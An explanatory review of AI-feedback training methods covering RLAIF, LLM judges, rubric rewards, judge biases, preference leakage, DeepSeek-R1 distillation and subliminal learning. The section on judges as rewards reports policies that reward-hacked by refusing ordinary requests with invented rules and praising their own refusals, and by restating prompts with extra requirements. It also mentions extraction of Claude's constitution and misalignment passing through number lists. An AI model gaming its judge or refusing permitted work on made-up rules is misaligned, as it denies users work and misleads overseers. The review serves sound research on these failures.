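Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer with probability 0.0001 and a mediocre one the rest of the time, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and β is 0.1. The excellent answer's weight grows by a factor of about 22,000 and the mediocre one's by about 400, so the excellent answer's probability rises to only 0.5%. The excellent answer might also be missing from a sample of the policy's answers, and then the judge can't label it. Fine-tuning on a strong teacher's answers shows the model good answers directly. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, Sharma and colleagues found that imitating a good teacher beat preference training from a weak start, even when the labels were perfect.

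The base model also mattered. Llama 7B gained little from preference training, and replacing its preference data with Mistral 7B's raised its win rate only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral 7B still reached 68.5% when trained on Llama's data, close to the 71.1% it reached with its own.

Lee and colleagues changed only the source of the labels and used human evaluators, so they can show that AI labels do about as well as human labels on these tasks. They never fine-tuned the small model on answers by PaLM 2 L, so their main result cannot rule out that this simpler use of the large model would have done better. Sharma and colleagues made that comparison, but without human labels or human evaluators. The model that labelled their preference data also evaluated the results. This should help RLAIF, as they point out, but a GPT-4 evaluator may also favour models that have learned to write like GPT-4.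 Sharma and colleagues also fixed their preference data in advance, whereas the policies of Lee and colleagues kept writing new answers during training.

A stronger judge cannot be the whole explanation, because direct RLAIF improved helpful dialogue when the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim, since they expect preference labels to stay useful when the raters are people, who find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. For a model, writing an answer may take less compute than comparing two, because it has less text to process. A developer with access to a strong model should therefore try fine-tuning on that model's answers first, then measure what the preference stage adds.

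### What Anthropic discloses in 2026

Anthropic still uses written principles, but in a very different form. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a move away from a simple list of rules. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the constitution gives the reasons behind each principle to help Claude apply it to new situations. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that some fixed prohibitions remain, such as the one on help with biological weapons.

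Claude also uses the constitution to produce training data. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) lists several kinds: material that teaches the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, answers that follow it, and "rankings of possible responses". The answers and rankings correspond to the two phases of the 2022 method. Anthropic adds that its approach has changed a great deal since it began training Claude with Constitutional AI in 2023, and that the constitution now has an even more central role.

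This confirms that AI feedback contributes to a leading commercial model but doesn't show how much. Anthropic's description doesn't give the number of rankings or the share of human labels, both of which the 2022 paper reported. The longer text also makes individual labels harder to trace, because a choice based on many pages of reasons can't be attributed to a single sentence. In 2022 each comparison used one short principle, so a researcher could look up which one had produced a doubtful label.

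A partial version leaked before publication. Willison recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used it in training.

### Dividing the labels between people and models

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a bias that affects every label. If a judge always favours confident answers, a policy trained on its labels will learn to sound confident, however many there are. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with the textbook, treats AI labels as a cheap and possibly biased substitute for human comparisons. It describes recent work that combines many AI labels with a few good human ones and gives conditions under which the human preferences can be recovered.

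Pooling human and AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, and the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. They suggest using AI labels for a first round of training and human labels for a second, or collecting far more AI labels than human ones.

Another option is to send people only the comparisons where human judgment is most useful. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose model labels every comparison, and a reward model trained on those labels scores the same pairs. The distribution of the scores shows which labels are probably wrong. People correct those labels, and the cycle repeats. The paper reports quality equal to that of full human labelling with a small fraction of the human effort.

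The benefit of human checking depends on which labels people check. Suppose a model labels 10,000 comparisons and gets 2,200 wrong, and the budget covers 1,000 human checks. If the 1,000 are chosen at random, people will correct about 220 errors, lowering the error rate from 22% to 19.8%. If the selection method finds pairs of which 60% are wrong, they will correct 600, and the rate will fall to 16%. At the 2023 prices, either version costs about $1,270, compared with $6,700 for having people label all the pairs. The selection method works less well for a consistent bias, because a reward model that has learned the bias will not flag the labels that express it, so it is worth keeping some random checks.

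Researchers can also use human labels to train the model that does the labelling. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), they trained a weak model on a labelled part of the data and had it label the rest. This costs less than using a leading commercial model as the judge, and the weak model learns the preferences of the people who made the original labels rather than applying its own.

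There are reasons besides accuracy to keep people involved. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgement to more cases, providing evidence about some fact, or having the authority to decide as representatives of the wider population. A model can take over the first two roles if it applies the designers' standards or gets the facts right often enough. It is much harder to see how it could take over the third, because correctly predicting what people would choose does not give them a say. The public could instead have a say in the principles. Bai and colleagues recommended that a larger group of stakeholders rewrite their principles.

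Lee and colleagues warn that a judge model's biases can pass into the policy and grow there. They want trained human experts to remain the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

### Easy comparisons first

People and models both find some pairs much harder to label than others. In *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025; Findings of the ACL, July 2026), Lin, Li and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels less often on pairs where the human raters had been less confident. Leaving out such pairs would give cleaner labels but leave the reward model unprepared for the close comparisons that come up during reinforcement learning. Their method keeps the hard pairs and puts them last in the reward model's training.

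The program builds pairs of known difficulty. For the easiest pairs, it instructs a model to write one good answer and one bad one, so the label is clear from the start. The next group pairs an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one, and the group after that pairs a deliberately good answer with an ordinary one. The last quarter consists of two ordinary answers, and only these pairs need a judge. The assumed ranking was wrong in 11–15% of the intermediate pairs when a 2-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, but in less than 4% with a 32-billion-parameter model.

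The following win rates are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, measured against the same model before this training:

| Pairs for the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, labelled as in Constitutional AI | 83% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary answers, labelled with reasoning and swapped order | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Mixed difficulty, easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
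| Mixed difficulty, stages in random order | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Mixed difficulty, hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

The first two rows differ only in how the program obtained the labels, so the reasoning and the swap together added 3 to 6 points. The last three rows use the same pairs, and their order made a difference of 11 to 13 points. A reward model that trains on the noisiest labels first apparently does not recover when it later trains on clean ones. Other methods of sorting pairs by difficulty did nearly as well, and sometimes better, when Lin and colleagues gave them the same mixed data. The main advantage of their own method is that it needs no extra computation to measure each pair's difficulty.

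The new method also did less damage to other abilities. On the MMLU exam, the Llama model scored 68.2% before training, 66.8% after ordinary RLAIF and 68.3% after the curriculum.

GPT-4o judged all the comparisons behind these win rates, and the opponent was a model without preference training, which is easy to beat. The results can be used to rank the labelling methods by GPT-4o's judgement. But the experiment didn't test human labels or use human evaluators, so it cannot extend Lee and colleagues' finding that people like the results of human and AI labels equally well.

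## Language-model judges as the reward during training

In direct RLAIF, a judge scores every new answer while the policy trains. The method suits essays, advice and other tasks where no program can check the answer. Lee and colleagues got good results with it on summaries and dialogue. However, training favours any answer the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. Researchers at Meta and Yale tested how long the scores stay reliable during this training.

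### Small judges that imitate a large one

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge that set their standard of quality. It scored answers from 0 to 9. The team then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples to predict its scores.

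Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges learned by fine-tuning on the reference judge's own reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² ÷ 81

A judge that predicts a score of 6 when the reference judge gave 9 receives a reward of 1 − (9 − 6)² ÷ 81 ≈ 0.89, and an invalid score receives −1.

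Each small judge then supplied the reward for training policies that started from Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. A reasoning judge needed 32 GPUs of its own, as many as the policy. Throughout training, the reference judge also scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts, but these scores were never used in the reward.

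### How the two scores diverged

Nearly all the policies eventually came close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. When that judge did not reason, the reference judge's score rose for a while and then fell sharply, which is the classic pattern of reward hacking. A larger training judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the one with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

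Both scores kept rising with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, so the scores alone suggested that the method had worked. The reference judge's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 of the answers and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused an ordinary request, such as one for 350 words on habits that lead to success, and cited an invented rule that forbade it. It then marked the response as finished and added a note praising the refusal. The reference judge accepted the invented rule and gave high scores. The team rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against this pattern, without success.

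The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the Qwen policies did not do as well. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. The two judges these policies fooled date from 2025, and newer judges may detect these particular tricks.

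### Agreement on a test set and accuracy during training

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 examples. The figures below are corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used for training | Agreement | Reference judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
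| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement does not predict reward hacking (last column). The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the one with the lowest did not, at least by the reference judge's scores. The difference was whether the judge copied the reference judge's reasoning. This may be because judges that copy the reasoning also share the reference judge's blind spots, so a policy that deceives one deceives the other.

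A judge that does well on a test set can still fail during training, because the policy can find answers of a kind the test set doesn't contain. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but contains a trick that makes the judge give it a 9. A test set of 738 answers would have a 93% chance of containing no such answer. A training run of 1,200 steps with 1,024 answers each would produce about 120 of them at that rate. If one appears in a group of eight and the other seven answers score 6, the average is 6.4, so the answer with the trick counts as +2.6 and the update makes the trick more likely. Eventually most answers use it, and the judge is wrong about most of what the policy writes even though its test result hasn't changed.

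A judge that does poorly on a test can still train a good policy, as Lee and colleagues' smallest judge did even though it often disagreed with people.

### Rubrics

With a single overall score, the judge has to decide what matters in an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave each label a weight. The judge marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted sum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

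reward = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

One of their prompts asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The table applies four criteria adapted from its rubric to two imaginary answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discusses the chemical properties of the acid and the solvents (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
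| Adds examples or detail (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not treat boric acid as an ionic compound (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Both answers receive a reward of 1.9 ÷ 2.9 = 0.66, so training would not favour the correct one. If the essential criterion had a weight of 2.0, the correct answer would receive 0.74 and the wrong one 0.49.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a single overall score by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical prompts. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers by criteria that physicians wrote:

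| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The rubric added 8.1 points when no reference answer was available and 4.2 when one was. But in these runs the judge read the rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The weighted sum did less well overall, so the results are better evidence for telling a judge what to look for than for using that formula. HealthBench scores may also be biased towards models trained on rubrics, since HealthBench uses rubrics too. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results. These objections apply less to the improvement on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions,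 which was up to 7% in relative terms.

The rubric writer can also be trained with reinforcement learning. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a writer and training a judge, using preference labels. The judge was rewarded for choosing the preferred answer, and the writer for producing rubrics that led the judge to choose it. Together they averaged 74.8% accuracy on a set of benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for a writer and judge trained separately.

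### What policies learn from rubrics

Written criteria did not prevent reward hacking in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined how such hacking happens. They trained a Qwen policy on medical and scientific prompts using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). They checked the judges' scores with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training.

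Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
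| gpt-oss-120b, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two percentage columns measure different things, so the rise during training is the better evidence. By the end, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credit that the weak judge gave the medical policy. On HealthBench, that policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

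Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of mistakes), credited claims or reasons that the answer never stated (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29%).

The strong judge did not solve the whole problem, because better marking cannot correct a rubric that leaves out important faults. Judges rated the trained policy above the original model when they had the rubric, but below it when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria only require an answer to include something, and a long answer full of claims is more likely to include it.

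### Order, length and the judge's own style

The order bias that Lee and colleagues found in their judges varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, while Qwen3-8B was off by 19.2, choosing one position about 69% of the time.

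The same judge can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the second in 91% of the cases where it clearly stuck to one position. Asking in both orders also helps identify unreliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judges matched the reference label on 60–69% of pairs when they chose the same answer in both orders, but on only 47–51% when they did not. When Xu and colleagues used their judge to label pairs for DPO, they kept only those with the same verdict in both orders.

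Length had a smaller effect in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. A small bias matters more in training than in a test, because the policy can make every answer longer.

A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, those answers may really be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compared each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with other judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in under 1% of judgements. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding them is little help.

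Language-model judges still favor their own answers when they grade with rubrics. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this preference as a ratio, with values above 1 showing self-preference. Among the answers most predictable to each judge, the ratio was 1.48 for coding and 1.03 for medicine. Familiar wording therefore does not fully explain the preference, at least for code.

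### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set, then asked the same three models to compare the students.

The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. If each of two students wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, each averages 50%, and the score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%.

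With Mistral 7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the scores were as follows:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data's author had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was small or absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with scores of −0.1% for one student model and 1.7% for the other. It also depends on the training method. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers supplied preference labels for DPO instead of answers to imitate.

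The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, so style is part of the cause. Instructing the judge differently did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. These results give more reason to doubt the GPT-4 evaluator in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

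### How well the remedies work

Using a stronger judge has the clearest measured benefit, as the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues shows. Having the judge reason at sufficient length also helps. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning, and policies trained with the judge that reasoned least showed the worst reward hacking. But the policies that scored highest with the judges that reasoned most included the one that invented rules, so a better judge may only make the remaining reward hacking harder to notice.

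Developers can also give the judge a good answer to compare against. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that this made judges more accurate and that a Llama model trained this way scored 58.7% on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues' policy did well on a version of the same benchmark by deceiving the judge, so such a score needs support from a different kind of test.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If a trick deceives each of three judges 10% of the time, it deceives a majority 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all share the same weakness. The two judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had similar weaknesses. Research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found that judges favour models from their own family, so a panel should include judges from several developers. Liu and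 colleagues' policy deceived two judges, both from OpenAI, and the team did not test a mixed panel.

Most work on panels of language-model judges uses them for evaluation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a panel to supply the training reward and makes the judges' disagreement part of the training signal. Xu and colleagues raised average accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2% by taking a majority vote of five judgements from one model, but they measured this on fixed benchmarks.

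Fresh human labels address the cause more directly. If people regularly label the policy's latest answers and developers retrain the judge on those labels, the judge learns about new tricks as they appear. None of these experiments tested this approach. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the judge during training, and their failed attempts to fix the judge with new instructions suggest that it needs new training data.

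Evaluating with a separate judge is useful but can't replace reading the answers. A separate judge revealed the reward hacking in Mahmoud and colleagues' study and in Liu and colleagues' tests of non-reasoning judges, but two separate judges failed to detect it in the policy that invented rules. The evaluation judge should also be unrelated to the model that wrote the training data, to avoid preference leakage.

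Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a test that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. The gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the three-model panel's score, so the test can indicate when to stop training, but it cannot reveal faults in the rubric.

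## Training on another model's answers: DeepSeek-R1 and subliminal learning

In distillation, a teacher model writes answers, and a student model learns to reproduce them by supervised fine-tuning. In preference training with a judge, the model being trained writes its own answers, and the judge scores them. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, imitating a strong teacher worked at least as well as preference training with a strong judge.

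Some early work trained a model on its own answers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 write more, along with answers. A program removed near-duplicates and malformed tasks, which left 52,445 instructions. In a sample of 200, only 54% were valid in every part. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this set still raised its score on unseen tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT. Much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like, because the original GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop.

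Other developers soon replaced the model's own answers with another model's. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes Alpaca, which used the same method to generate prompts but took the answers from text-davinci-003, a newer OpenAI model.

### Rejection sampling in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used model-written answers on a larger scale to train R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The company's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), has a long supplement on the data.

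The team trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved hard problems but sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning. To make the reasoning more readable, the team collected R1-Zero's correct solutions to several thousand problems. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned the base model on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning again.

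The model from this stage generated the main dataset through rejection sampling. It produced several solutions to each problem, and the team kept only those with a correct answer. As with random search, if the attempts are independent, a model with a 20% success rate on a problem has a 1 − 0.8^16 = 0.97 chance of producing at least one correct solution in 16 samples. Discarding the failures leaves solutions that are better than the model's average output, so training on them can improve even the model that generated them.

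A program checked the answers where possible. For other problems, the DeepSeek-V3 assistant compared the answer with a reference answer. The team also removed solutions with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and many of these came from V3's fine-tuning data.

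| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | | |

The whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens. General requests make up over a fifth of the examples but only 6% of the text, so the training is mostly in mathematics and code. Nearly all the examples contain a single question and answer, which the team thinks may limit R1 in longer conversations.

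The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Alibaba trained its larger Qwen 3 models, and Xiaomi its MiMo 7B, in a similar sequence of stages.

### Six students and a comparison with reinforcement learning

The DeepSeek team then fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. All scores are percentages for a single attempt:

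| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
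| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but did much worse on science and programming. The choice of student also matters. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did about as well as a Llama model more than twice its size, although both learned from the same examples.

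Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench, probably because a small model rarely solves hard problems alone, so reinforcement learning has few correct answers to reinforce. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and their answers became longer and more repetitive. But small models can improve through reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics later used it to reach 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version. Its score was still less than half that of the distilled 7B model in the table.

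The comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the teacher. R1 is far larger than its students and got its abilities from reinforcement learning, so these results support training one large model this way and copying its skills into small ones. They don't show that distillation can replace reinforcement learning for the most capable models, and the DeepSeek team agrees that further progress may need more reinforcement learning. The team also expected that applying it to the students after distillation would improve them substantially, but left that experiment to others.

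Contamination could have inflated the AIME scores, since the 2024 problems were already on the web. R1 solved 75% of the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training. This is only slightly below its 2024 result, so contamination probably explains little of R1's own score.

The team suggests that a model's solutions make good training material because people often leave out the steps where they check a result or abandon a wrong approach, while R1's solutions include them. The team also states in the supplement that students of a strong teacher consistently beat models trained on human-written data, but it doesn't compare the six students with any model trained on human solutions to the same problems.

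### What a check of the final answer lets through

A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Suppose a model solves a multiple-choice question with four options in 10% of attempts and guesses in the other 90%. A quarter of the guesses will be right, so 32.5% of all attempts pass a check of the final answer. More than two-thirds of those are lucky guesses, and the student learns from their reasoning too. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a number or an equation, but two mistakes can still cancel out. Mathematical proofs are judged by their reasoning, but the DeepSeek team left them out of its reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to determine.

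For code, the reliability of the check depends on the quality of the tests. The team had a language model write programs that generate test cases for 7,655 competition problems. The team then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest chose tests that known wrong solutions failed. These tests catch the kinds of mistakes that earlier programmers made, but a model may make new kinds.

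Rejection sampling also favours easy problems. With 16 attempts each, a problem with a 90% success rate yields about 14 correct solutions on average, while one with a 2% success rate yields 0.3. If developers keep every correct solution, the easy problem gets 45 times as many examples. Keeping at most one solution per problem reduces the imbalance, but the hard problem has only a 28% chance of appearing. Developers can make more attempts at hard problems, which takes more compute, or drop problems that the model nearly always solves, as the Olmo team did.

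Essays and advice have no final answer to check. DeepSeek found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a reference, but that this method did not work well for long or open-ended writing. The team therefore had people verify the output for general requests, so the standard depends on what those people notice.

### A preference hidden in numbers

The R1 data also shaped the model's writing style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I", because the annotators and the rewriting prompts favoured that style. The DeepSeek team warns that users may trust such reasoning too much, and stresses that the style comes from the team's design choices rather than human-like intelligence. In 2025, researchers found that a student model can also pick up a trait that, unlike this one, no reader can see in the training data.

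They called this subliminal learning. According to Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, the authors included Alex Cloud of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI. The preprint appeared in July 2025, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction at the start of the conversation, saying that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any reply containing anything except numbers and separators. The student, a copy of the same model without that prompt, trains on the remaining lists. When researchers later ask for its favourite animal, it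 names cats more often than it did before training.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a student of an owl-loving teacher also mentions owls in answers to everyday questions. The original study found subliminal learning reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for four animals with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

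Cloud and colleagues then used misaligned teachers, which tend to give harmful answers. According to Nature Asia, a website of the journal's publisher, students trained on these teachers' number lists also began to give harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations. This experiment matters more than the one with animals because a developer might well use a model with an undetected fault to generate training data.

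The transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, for example when both were GPT-4.1. Nature Asia also reports the team's caution that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that more complex traits need further study.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) presents it as a result about small steps near shared starting weights. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training on a trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, let J stand for the table of numbers that gives how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

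student's step = learning rate × JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying each component of this step by the matching component of Δ and adding the products shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (student's step) = learning rate × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the teacher took a gradient step that lowered the loss on the trait, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds for any input, including one unrelated to the trait.

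Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and that training on the trait moves the teacher's first weight to 0.1. On one unrelated input, the output is twice the first weight plus the second, so the teacher's output is 0.2 and the student's is 0. Training the student on the teacher's output with a learning rate of 0.1 moves its weights to 0.04 and 0.02. On another input, the output is the second weight minus twice the first, so the teacher's output is −0.2. Starting again from 0, the student's weights move to 0.04 and −0.02. The first weight moves towards 0.1 in both cases. It would stay at 0 only on an input where it has no effect on the output.

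The proof no longer applies if the student starts from different weights, because the same gap in outputs can then push it in an unrelated direction. The proof also covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* points out that the student may stop moving in the right direction once the teacher is far from the shared starting point.

### Learning digits from noise

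Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps, using an experiment designed by Cloud and colleagues. The experiment uses a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. Its extra outputs are not trained, but they still change because they depend on the same inner layers.

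The student starts from the same weights and trains only on random noise, learning to copy the teacher's three extra outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) emphasises that this training uses no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's ten digit outputs. The student still recognised 55% of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

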